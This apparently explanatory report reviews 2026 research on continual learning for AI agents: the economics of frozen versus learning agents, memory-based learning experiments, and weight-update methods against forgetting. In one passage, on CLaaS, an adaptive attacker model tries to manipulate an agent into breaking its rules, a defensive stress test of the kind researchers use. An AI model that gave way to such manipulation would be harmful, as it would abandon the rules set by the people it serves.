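The study is good evidence that a model can pass on experience without learning from each conversation as it happens. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention continuing training on top workers' chats and the possibility that different groups had different versions. The model therefore seems to have stayed fixed between updates, though they don't describe the schedule. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, perhaps because one person seldom meets them, while the model was trained on examples from the whole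 company.

The study is also evidence that a model needs a source of workplace experience. The vendor trained the model on the company's own conversations, and the study didn't test a general model without that training. When the tool had too little data on a situation, it made no suggestion and the worker had to manage alone. Managers also met each worker every week and might explain the fix for a new software bug or the effect of a tax change. A frozen model wouldn't know about either until its next update, unless someone put the information in its context.

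The size of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of service work. The support chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and customer satisfaction in surveys hardly changed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in consumer customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose results are consistent with a stronger effect on the customer's experience than on whether the problem gets solved. The American tool also dates from 2020, and current models are much more capable.

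### When a learner overtakes a frozen agent

In an invented example, a new employee produces 12 units in the first period and 30 in every later one, while an agent with frozen weights and no memory produces 24 in every period. Their total output is equal after three periods, so in this example learning on the job is worth waiting for only if the work lasts longer than that.

| Length of job in periods | Employee's total output | Frozen agent's total output |
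|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 42 | 48 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 | 162 | 144 |
| 12 | 342 | 288 |

The frozen agent is ahead for two periods, they draw level after three, and by the twelfth the employee has produced almost 19% more. If s is the learner's output in the first period, h its output afterwards and f the output of the frozen agent, they draw level after n periods, where:

n = (h − s) ÷ (h − f)

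Here that is 18 ÷ 6 = 3 periods. An employee who starts at 18 draws level after two periods, and one who produces nothing at first needs five. The support workers started at 1.8 problems an hour and later reached 2.5, so their starting level was 72% of their later one, much closer than for the employee in the example. If she also started at 72% of her later level of 30, she would draw level after 1.4 periods.

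The frozen agent's output matters more the closer it is to the experienced employee's. If the agent produces 27 units, the employee needs six periods to catch up. At 29 she needs eighteen, and at 30 she never catches up. New releases can also make up for an agent's inability to learn the job, if they improve quickly enough. If the developer's new versions raise the agent's output by one unit each period, the employee draws level after four periods, leads by at most three units, and falls behind for good after the ninth.

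The relevant length of a job is how long the knowledge lasts. If employees leave after two periods and each replacement starts at 12, they average 21 units per period and the frozen agent stays ahead however long the work continues. This is a realistic concern in customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 each. Knowledge can also expire because the product or the rules change, though that would probably hurt the frozen agent too.

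These totals exclude cost. If the employee costs 10 units per period and the agent costs 1, the employee adds a net 2 units in the first period and 20 in each later one, while the agent adds 23 in every period, so the employee never catches up. Such a firm has little reason to choose the employee, and the more useful comparison is between a frozen agent and one that learns.

Suppose the learning agent also starts at 24 and reaches 30 in the second period. Over twelve periods it produces 66 more units than the frozen one, and a buyer would pay up to the value of those units for the ability to learn. But if a file of notes could bring the frozen agent up to 28, changing the weights would add only two more units per period, and a private copy of the model wouldn't be worth running if it cost more than that. Demand for learning is strong in this example, but demand for learning in the weights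 depends on how much of the improvement can't be achieved with notes.

### Where the comparison with workers fails

A firm has to train each employee separately, but it can copy a trained agent. In the example, the employee produces 18 units less in her first period than she does later, so a firm that trains fifty employees loses 900 units of output. A firm that trains one agent with the same shortfall loses 18, and the other forty-nine agents can start with what the first one learned. Copying makes specific training far more attractive to a large firm than it is with people, but it helps a firm that needs only one agent much less.

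Copying also changes who would train models in general skills. A vendor can train a model on common tasks for many customers at once, so a single customer gains little by paying for the same training itself. It may do better to wait for the vendor's next release.

In Becker's theory, a firm shares the return on firm-specific training with the worker so that the worker will stay. An AI agent doesn't resign, so a firm that owned what its agent had learned, and could move it to another supplier, would have no such reason to share. It could pay the whole cost of training and keep the whole return, which would give it a stronger incentive to train than any employer of people has.

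But depending on the contract, the learning may belong to the vendor, which would create the lock-in that Patel predicts. If every new agent starts at 24 and reaches 30 after one period, switching loses the customer 6 units once, so the vendor could raise its prices by up to 6 units in total before the customer would do better to leave. If learning takes many months, the vendor could charge much more. A customer who expects this will hesitate to spend time teaching the agent unless the vendor offers a lower price at the start or promises to hand over what the agent has learned. The vendor might also retire the underlying model, which would affect the customer much as losing a trained worker would.

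With pooled learning, the vendor is in the position of the worker in Becker's account of general training. It takes the skill to other customers, as a trained worker takes it to other employers, so it should pay for the training, which it could do by charging less while customers are teaching the model. This gives some theoretical support to Patel's guess that developers will offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions. However, Becker's result assumes strong competition. A vendor with few rivals might get the training for nothing, as airlines do when they hire pilots trained by the armed forces.

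Becker argued that a trained worker is unlike an unpatented invention, because competitors can copy the invention but nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it. He thought this gave people an incentive to invest in training. The support tool weakens that argument, because the vendor trained a model on the best workers' conversations and the company then offered the results to their colleagues. If a firm's lessons reach its competitors through a shared model, the firm is in the same position as an inventor without a patent, and it may decide not to teach the model anything that gives it an advantage.

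Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top performers followed the AI tool's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If these workers stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the model will have less to learn from and may handle new problems badly. The researchers ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide. A vendor that wants a pooled model to keep improving may have to pay both its customers and their most skilled employees.

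## Experiments on agents that learn while their weights stay frozen

In the invented example, a file of notes gave a frozen agent most of the benefit of learning. Researchers ran many experiments in 2026 to test whether real notes do as well. The agents in these experiments learn only by writing to an external memory, mostly as text.

### From a finished task to a stored rule

*Learning on the Job*, by Valentin Tablan, Scott Taylor and Kristoffer Bernhem, describes such a memory in unusual detail. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the system they tested. Spark's installation notes describe it as a private store that a whole software team shares. With Spark, the invoice agent that booked the coffee-machine bill under repairs would learn from its mistake roughly as follows.

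1. The agent finishes the task, and feedback arrives afterwards. It may be a one-bit verdict (the booking was right or wrong) or a correction that gives the right account. The system discards anything the agent tries to store during the task, which keeps confident mistakes out of the memory.
2. The software around the model gives it one more turn. The context now holds the whole conversation, the feedback and, after a correction, a list of differences between what the agent did and what it should have done.
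3. The agent writes one rule that joins a situation to an action: when a bill comes from this supplier, book it under equipment leases. A checking program refuses the rule if it leaves out a detail that matters, such as the exact name of the account. An agent that knows only that it failed may write a warning against booking the bill under repairs, but its instructions forbid guessing the right account.
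4. The agent adds a title and the question that a later agent might ask in the middle of a similar task. Spark then rejects malicious or worthless entries and merges duplicates.
5. When the next bill arrives, the software adds a reminder to search the memory. Spark ranks the rules by relevance and by how useful agents have found them. The best matches enter the context window, where the agent can follow them.

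When two suppliers look alike but need different accounts, the agent writes one rule with a branch for each. Each branch has to name something a later agent can observe, such as a line on the bill for a technician's visit. The instructions also forbid saving names and account numbers, so the rules should hold fewer personal details than a conversation log would.

### Bank customers who come back

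Tablan and colleagues tried this on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a public set of tests for agents. In each task, a second language model plays a customer whose goal the agent can't see. The agent has to work out the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the bank's records end up exactly right. Published success rates for leading models were around 25%, and only about 40% when testers put the relevant documents in the prompt.

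Each agent attempted every task four times, trying all 97 once before trying any a second time. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The others had the same search tool and a memory that started empty. Each set-up produced 388 conversations, with the following success rates.

| What the agent could draw on besides the documents | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
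|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own rules, from one-bit verdicts | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Its own rules, from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished rules | 28.9% | 31.4% |

For Mistral Large, a model with public weights, verdicts raised success to 1.6 times the baseline and corrections to 2.6 times. On the first attempt, the agent with corrections solved 9 tasks and the baseline agent solved 6, a gap that chance could explain. On the fourth attempt, the agent with corrections solved 23. The baseline agent never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. Mistral Large solved 22 of those at least once with corrections but only 5 with verdicts, since an agent that knows only that it failed must still find the right answer itself.

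Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, also improved with corrections, solving 26 tasks at the first attempt and 48 at the fourth. Of the 57 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 28 at least once in the four attempts. The researchers skipped the verdict-only test for this model because of its cost. Sonnet 5 still failed 49 tasks at the fourth attempt, although it had already solved each of them or received the right answer, so missing knowledge was only part of the problem.

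Tablan and colleagues also gave each model the frozen rules that the other had built up from corrections. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's rules than with its own, and better than Sonnet 5 did without any. Each model had solved some tasks while learning that the other had never solved alone. Given the rules of the model that had solved them, the other succeeded in about 31% of attempts in both directions, though one direction rests on only seven tasks. This may weaken the lock-in that Patel predicts, because a customer that owns its rules as text could move them to another supplier's model and keep much of their value. The customer might still come to depend on whoever runs the memory.

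There are good reasons to discount these results. The Memory Company gains commercially if Spark looks good, though it has released the test software and data. The feedback came from the benchmark's own scoring program and had no noise, whereas an accountant may correct a mistake late, wrongly or not at all. Each figure comes from a single run.

The experiment by Tablan and colleagues is good evidence that a frozen agent can learn to handle a case it has met before, but it is less clear whether the agent learned anything that would help with cases beyond these 97. The researchers argue that the memory does more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and the agent has to recognise the situation from the conversation. That seems fair, but the first attempts are evidence against any broader learning. Late in the first round, the memory held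 lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents still did only about as well as agents without memory. The researchers suggest that the tasks have little in common, so a lesson from one doesn't help with another.

### Lessons applied to the wrong tasks

A rule can also do damage if the agent follows it where it doesn't apply. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this with an agent that repaired faulty programs over 12 rounds. The faults fell into nine families, some of which recurred in later rounds. After each round the model proposed an instruction of at most 360 characters. The system kept it only if it improved results on new tests from the same family and didn't harm results on earlier tests.

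In eight runs that all began with faults in boundary conditions (how a program handles the edges of a range), the first accepted instruction raised the average score on that family of faults by 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the agent used the instruction for every task, its score on another family fell by 0.46. The tests missed this damage because the agent hadn't yet seen the other families.

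Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 longer comparisons with the families in random order, using Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model. Averaged over the whole run, the agent scored 0.793 if it never learned, 0.785 if it applied each lesson everywhere, and 0.848 if it kept a separate lesson for each family. The agent with separate lessons scored 0.900 at the end of the run, so the gains lasted for 12 rounds. The 27 runs together stored only 63 instructions, a little over two per run, and none lowered the next score. On 17 occasions a family with a stored instruction came back, but no replacement passed the tests, so the agents didn't improve on the one lesson they had learned for a family.

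The strict tests are partly responsible for this. A looser rule allowed 287 updates and raised the final score on a separate set of tasks from 0.862 to 0.953, but 11 of those updates lowered the next score. A company that can't accept any loss of ability may therefore have to give up a lot of learning, even when the agent stores what it learns as plain text.

The separate lessons also relied on labels giving each task's family, which an office would rarely have. When a trained sorter chose the lesson instead, the agent's average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. When the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong lesson, the agent did worse than with no lesson. Separate lessons gave no reliable benefit to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was already good at these repairs. It scored 0.914 with them and 0.909 without learning. That fits Amodei's view that a stronger model has less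 to learn on the job, at least when the work is as familiar as these repairs.

### Memories that get worse with use

An agent in real use would add to its memory for months. To keep that memory short, many systems have the model rewrite its lessons as new experience arrives, merging new with old. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this rewriting tends to help at first and then do harm.

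In the most striking test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. It solved all 19 every time without memory. It then wrote and rewrote lessons from the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time, and after ten rounds it solved only 10. When it instead summarised all the solutions in one step, it still solved all 19. A wider test of 33 puzzles, repeated ten times, is probably a better guide to the size of the effect. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

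The researchers also gave four newer models full control over their own memory, including the ability to delete entries, and tracked them for 400 steps.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Of the four models, only Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory. Greater ability didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.5, the best at these puzzles, had almost no room to improve and ended 10 points lower.

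Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error. The model merges experiences that don't belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, or fits a lesson too closely to the few cases it has seen. Each rewrite then builds on the previous one's mistakes. With the ordinary rewriting method, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on a version of the puzzles. It scored 50.0% when it could add lessons but not edit old ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old ones while writing. It scored 76.6% when it kept the raw records of earlier attempts and wrote no lessons. But the researchers don't regard raw records as a lasting solution, because the records grow without limit.

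Spark has some protection against this kind of decay, since its instructions forbid the agent to weaken a verified rule. Its success rate with corrections was also highest in the fourth round, after 291 earlier conversations. But four encounters with each case is a short test, and Spark still merges and summarises entries in the background.

Compression loses facts even when nothing in the summary is wrong. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) describes an experiment that put 2,000 facts about drugs into a Claude model's context, had the model compress them into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, and asked it about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were no longer there. The compression was severe, at about one and a half characters per fact, and Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival kind of store, which returned all 20. Still, Patel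 met the same kind of failure when Claude Code summarised a long session and dropped the reasons for earlier changes. The model in the experiment reported the loss, though, which an agent that undoes a good decision doesn't do.

Two surveys reach similar conclusions. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that letting an agent's memory grow without limit harms the agent because errors spread through the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that stored experience helps only when something controls what is stored and what is retrieved. The second survey's starkest example is the work of Zhang and colleagues, so the survey adds less independent support than it may seem to.

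### New work in a familiar setting

Most jobs consist of new tasks that resemble old ones. To test whether memory helps with these, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out three comparisons in which the same agent does the same tasks: with its memory wiped, with its full history in the context window, and with a fixed set of documents to search. The second tests whether extra text alone explains the gain, and the third tests whether the agent needed reference material rather than experience.

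*Continual Learning Bench* makes the comparisons with a wiped memory and with the full history. Its designers, mostly at Berkeley, Wisconsin and the company Snorkel AI, built six kinds of work, each a sequence of tasks with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names, and it scores more if it needs fewer searches. They measure learning as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

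gain = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the agent's average score with its memory, r₀ is its score on the same tasks without memory, and r_max is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, almost the same as the model gained from its plain history. Another system, which maintains a growing playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as plain history. The sequences were only tens of tasks long, so the history mostly fit in the context window, but the history of a year of work would not.

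Memory helped most in forecasting sales and in mapping which radio channels were in use. It added almost nothing in poker, in studies of disease or in work on a codebase. The codebase result may mean that agents are failing to learn, since experts had judged that there was something to learn, or that a codebase already holds most of what an agent needs, as Amodei argued. In the database task, a migration renamed tables and changed formats halfway through, and the designers often saw agents cling to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

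*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger test and closer to office work. It contains 120 tasks, across 89 roles, that more than 50 professionals wrote from their own jobs. Each task has five levels, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old design for a processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes the design lacks, uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. The agent passes a level only if its work satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items.

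Seventeen combinations of model and agent software took the exam with frozen weights, and each agent kept its memory from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a separate run, where it could see which part of the checklist it had failed and submit once more, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median gain between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%.

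These figures are weak evidence of lasting learning, because an agent could use the feedback to repair the same work and keep nothing afterwards. The exam's designers acknowledge that nobody ran the agents with their memory wiped. The fall in the median pass rate from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth doesn't show that memory decays, because a failure at any level ends the task. The choice of agent software made more difference than the feedback did. Six models averaged 28.2% with one program and 16.8% with another, though the two programs differ in much more than memory.

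### How much of the demand written rules could meet

The coffee-machine bill is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning. The same supplier will send another bill, the correct account can be stated in one sentence, the accountant knows the answer, and the agent can tell from the supplier's name which rule applies. Much of what a newcomer learns at a firm is similar, including house rules, exceptions to policy and the habits of particular customers. Notes on a frozen model look good enough to meet that part of the demand, if someone gives reliable corrections and removes outdated rules. They would probably remove much of the frustration of repeating a correction, but no experiment has measured what share of any job consists of such lessons.

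Maintaining such notes requires deciding which lessons to keep, where each applies and when to stop rewriting them. Cheng's and Zhang's results suggest that a poorly maintained memory can be worse than none.

Patel's video editor is a harder case, because none of these experiments has shown a frozen agent steadily improving, through practice, at a skill that nobody can put into words. Most of them measure a checkable result, such as a correct record or a working program, and there is no such test for an editor's sense of pace. The task closest to a skill of judgement was poker against opponents with a hidden strategy, where memory made almost no difference. *Continual Learning Bench* didn't test any system that changes its weights, so its poor poker results can't show that such a system would have done better.

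## Experiments on changing the weights, and the problem of forgetting

Researchers have tested agents that change their weights, mostly with models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Much of their work concerns forgetting, because a change to one weight can damage everything else that the weight helps with. Adding a note avoids this problem because it leaves the old notes as they were.

In training, a program measures the network's error on some examples, called the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If a developer trains the invoice agent only on bills for coffee machines, the loss depends only on its errors on those bills. A weight that also helps the agent recognise repairs will move whenever this improves its handling of leases, and nothing in the training pushes the weight back. If the developer mixes old and new examples, training favours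 weights that suit both, and the agent keeps its old skill.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this failure in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. The easiest way to prevent it is never to change the weights, but then the network learns nothing. The trade-off between keeping what a network knows and letting it learn more is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on one task after another for a long time can also lose the ability to learn new ones. A system that learns for years could therefore fail even if it forgot nothing, and a test with only a few tasks probably wouldn't reveal this.

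### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. They reasoned that a large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good solution to a new task close to the solution for the old one. To find it, their method resists changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

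L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the weight's importance, approximates how sharply the loss on task A rises as the weight moves away from θ*_A,ᵢ. λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

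In an example network with a single weight θ, task A has its optimum at 0 and an importance of 4, so its loss is ½ × 4 × θ², or 2θ². The loss on task B is ½(θ − 1)². Plain training on B moves the weight to 1, where the loss on B is 0 and the loss on A is 2. With λ = 1, training instead minimises ½(θ − 1)² + 2θ². The slope of this sum is 5θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 0.2, where the loss on A is 0.08 and the loss on B is 0.32.

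| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Training on both tasks together would also end at 0.2, so in this example the penalty fully replaces task A's data. In a real network it does so only roughly, because the loss on the old task isn't a simple parabola and the method treats each weight separately.

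With one weight, every improvement on B makes A worse. Suppose there is a second weight, with an importance of only 0.1 for task A, and task B needs the two weights to add up to 1. With λ = 1, the important weight moves to about 0.02 and the unimportant one to about 0.89. The loss on A is then about 0.04 and the loss on B about 0.004, so the network has learned B with very little damage to A. Spare weights make the trade-off much milder, but each new task probably leaves fewer of them.

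Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. For each task they chose a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn to read the digits afresh. With plain training, the network lost its earlier skills. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned both, and its errors grew only modestly as the number of tasks rose.

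They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching between games and sometimes returning to earlier ones. An agent could earn up to 1 point per game, with the full point for playing at least as well as a human. Agents trained with the penalty learned several games, while the total under plain training stayed below 1 out of 10 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit images that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

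### Training on the past again

Developers can also keep old examples and mix them into later training, a method called replay. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes replay as the most direct remedy for forgetting, but notes that it needs storage and raises privacy problems when the stored examples are real. Penalties on changing weights, such as elastic weight consolidation, need no old data. Separate modules, the other common remedy, limit how much learning one task helps with the next.

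The number of examples stored for replay also grows with time. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a system that keeps up to m examples from each earlier round of training, so round k can draw on up to m(k − 1) old ones. If the invoice agent trained every night and kept 100 examples each time, it would have 36,400 old examples by the last night of the year. A provider that used replay to train on customers' pooled corrections would keep those corrections for as long as it wanted the model to remember them.

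A model may be able to generate its own replay data instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model of 2 million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition on three-digit numbers, one task after another. When training also kept the model's predictions stable on examples it had generated, forgetting disappeared. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model, on a mixture of new data, some of the model's original training data and examples that the unmodified model had generated. The report warns that without such measures, forgetting can weaken a model's reasoning and its safeguards. But this was a single round of training, and a model that keeps learning after deployment would go through many.

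*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a study with the engineering company Bosch, tested a more unusual form of replay on factory data, in which old examples are reconstructed from the network itself. When a network learns to sort inputs into classes, ordinary training tends towards a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The weights therefore carry information about those examples, and the method uses it to rebuild approximate versions, which it mixes with the new data.

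Janetzky and colleagues first tested this method on public image collections and a public industrial dataset. They then used it to predict when machines would need maintenance, based on Bosch's own records from a high-volume precision-machining process, and finally tested it on streaming data from machines. They report large gains throughout. The method meets a practical need, because manufacturers often can't store old data for retraining. Still, predicting maintenance from machine readings is a much narrower task than office work, and the study didn't involve a language model.

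The method also matters for privacy, because if someone can rebuild training examples from a network's weights, deleting the original records may not be enough to remove what they contain. It is unclear how well this would work on a large language model, but a customer can't assume that what a model learns in its weights is private just because nobody can read them.

### Google's nested learning and "sleep"

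Researchers at Google have tried to design models that learn at several speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced Hope, a design that adds a chain of blocks between the context, which changes with every token, and the fixed weights. Each block accumulates corrections over a set number of steps before updating its weights. One block might update every hundred steps and the next every thousand, so fast blocks can absorb recent material while slow ones preserve older knowledge.

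*Nested Learning* also points out that training leaves some knowledge outside the weights. Training software usually keeps a running average of recent updates, known as momentum, which the finished model doesn't include. If a developer resumes training without it, the model may learn new things less easily.

Some of the same researchers concluded that Hope only postpones forgetting. It doesn't add capacity, and a block can still lose knowledge unless something moves that knowledge to a slower block before the next update. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a phase in which the model stops taking input. In the first part, the system activates new parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster block has learned. In the second part, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice data and trains on it. It learns to write better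 data from a reward of 1 if training on the data improves its performance and 0 if it doesn't.

One test trained models on short texts, then measured whether they could answer questions about the texts without seeing them again. The comparison included SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also generates its own training data. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | After one text | After 200 texts |
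|---|---|---|
| No training on the texts | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The model learned almost nothing from ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the gain came from practice. This fits the example of the invoice agent, whose adapter is trained overnight on several dozen invented exchanges. But the experiment didn't include a frozen model that could look up the texts, which would probably have scored much higher than 46.2%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a company should store its documents in weights.

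The language test is closer to learning a skill. Models learned Kalamang and then Manchu, two languages they hadn't seen in training, and translated phrases into English. A model that learned both only through its context lost most of its gains, while the version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. Two languages are far less than a worker learns over a career, though.

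Behrouz and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, sleep raised the model's 2024 score from 73.8 to 79.2, but its 2025 score only from 68.1 to 69.0. On-policy self-distillation, the method Patel has some hope for, raised the 2024 score to 76.6 but lowered the 2025 score slightly, to 67.4.

Google Research published a post about the sleep method on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, noted that the post announces no product, gives no computing cost for a sleep cycle and describes learning from documents rather than users' conversations. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results. The cost matters most for the market, because a provider could hardly run a sleep cycle every night if each one cost nearly as much as a full training run.

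### Learning from conversations that happen once

A model can't practise Patel's court case thousands of times, because it happens only once. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system for this situation called *CLaaS*, short for continual learning as a service. It sits behind an ordinary chat interface, saves each conversation with a score, trains an adapter on the saved conversations in the background, and loads the updated adapter into the running model. Each conversation can contribute to many updates before the system discards it.

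Fallah and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B in 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to follow several complex rules while a second model talked to it and tried to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the model improved, so fine-tuning the model once couldn't solve the problem. Against this attacker, the untrained model followed its rules 27.2% of the time. They divided the scenarios into five batches of twenty and tested the model on all 100 after each batch. The figures are averages over nine trials.

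| Method | Success on all batches at the end | Success on batches not yet seen | Later loss on earlier batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Earlier scenarios as examples in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

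This is the strongest result here in favour of changing the weights. The model learned from about a hundred conversations, while the products Patel had in mind have millions of users. What it learned also helped in scenarios it hadn't met. The agents that kept notes on bank customers showed no clear gain of that kind on their first attempts.

But the differences between the two tests favour CLaaS. Every scenario called for the same skill, resisting manipulation, whereas the bank tasks had little in common. A program could also check whether the model had kept each rule, and few offices can score work so reliably. The comparison with in-context learning is weak too, because the context held examples from earlier scenarios, and an agent that had written short lessons instead, as agents using Spark do, might have done better.

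Reusing old conversations also has limits, because the older a conversation is, the less it resembles what the current model would do. With REINFORCE++, success improved as the system kept each conversation for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. The self-distillation method tolerated 50. A provider with thousands of private adapters would have to find settings that work for customers with different kinds of work, or notice quickly when an adapter starts to fail.

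### Which changes need new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July paper mostly from Berkeley, compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B. Two leave the weights alone: one improves the model's instructions and the other improves a playbook of lessons. Four change all the weights, through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or self-distillation. Of the last two, one compresses a text into small extra parameters and the other makes temporary changes for each input.

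The experiments run in stages, and after each stage the researchers test the model on every stage. Forgetting shows up in a measure called backward transfer:

backward transfer = average over earlier stages of (score at the end − score just after learning that stage)

If the invoice agent scores 70% on repairs just after training on them and 55% after learning three other kinds of bill, repairs contribute −15 points.

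In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, the method that rewrites the instructions, improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Of the eight methods, only SDFT, a self-distillation method, finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDFT trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous version's predictions, a restraint similar in spirit to the penalty in elastic weight consolidation.

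The same restraint did harm when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained the model on facts that differed between them. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Among the methods that changed the weights, only GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did not have its scores on new and unchanged facts move in opposite directions. On new facts, it averaged only 1.6 points above the original model.

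The paper came closest to testing unwritten knowledge with a finance task. The model read companies' annual filings in order from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single filing contains very little information about this, so a learner has to pick up a faint pattern across many of them, perhaps as a video editor learns what an audience likes. Rewriting the instructions produced general advice about reading accounts and worsened predictions for later years. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, against roughly 50% for guessing.

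But SDFT's accuracy on past years stayed at about 50%, which would be odd if it had found a lasting pattern. There are also very few future years to test towards the end of the sequence, so one unusual year could account for much of the rise. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it rewards bad reasoning when a share price happens to move as predicted.

In the last experiment, the agent did chains of tasks in an email application, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success on the same chains from 0 to 40.0%, but Qwen3-8B learned from a stronger agent's successful work rather than from its own experience.

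The paper concludes that methods based on instructions are insufficient in most of these situations. That seems right for a fixed page of instructions, but none of the eight methods gave the model a large store of notes to search, which is the most natural way to handle a changed fact. A frozen agent can look up the name of a company's new chief executive without overwriting the old one in its weights. The case for changing the weights is stronger when the lesson is a skill or a faint pattern, as in CLaaS and perhaps in the share prices, than when it is a fact that changes.

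### Weights and memory in the same test

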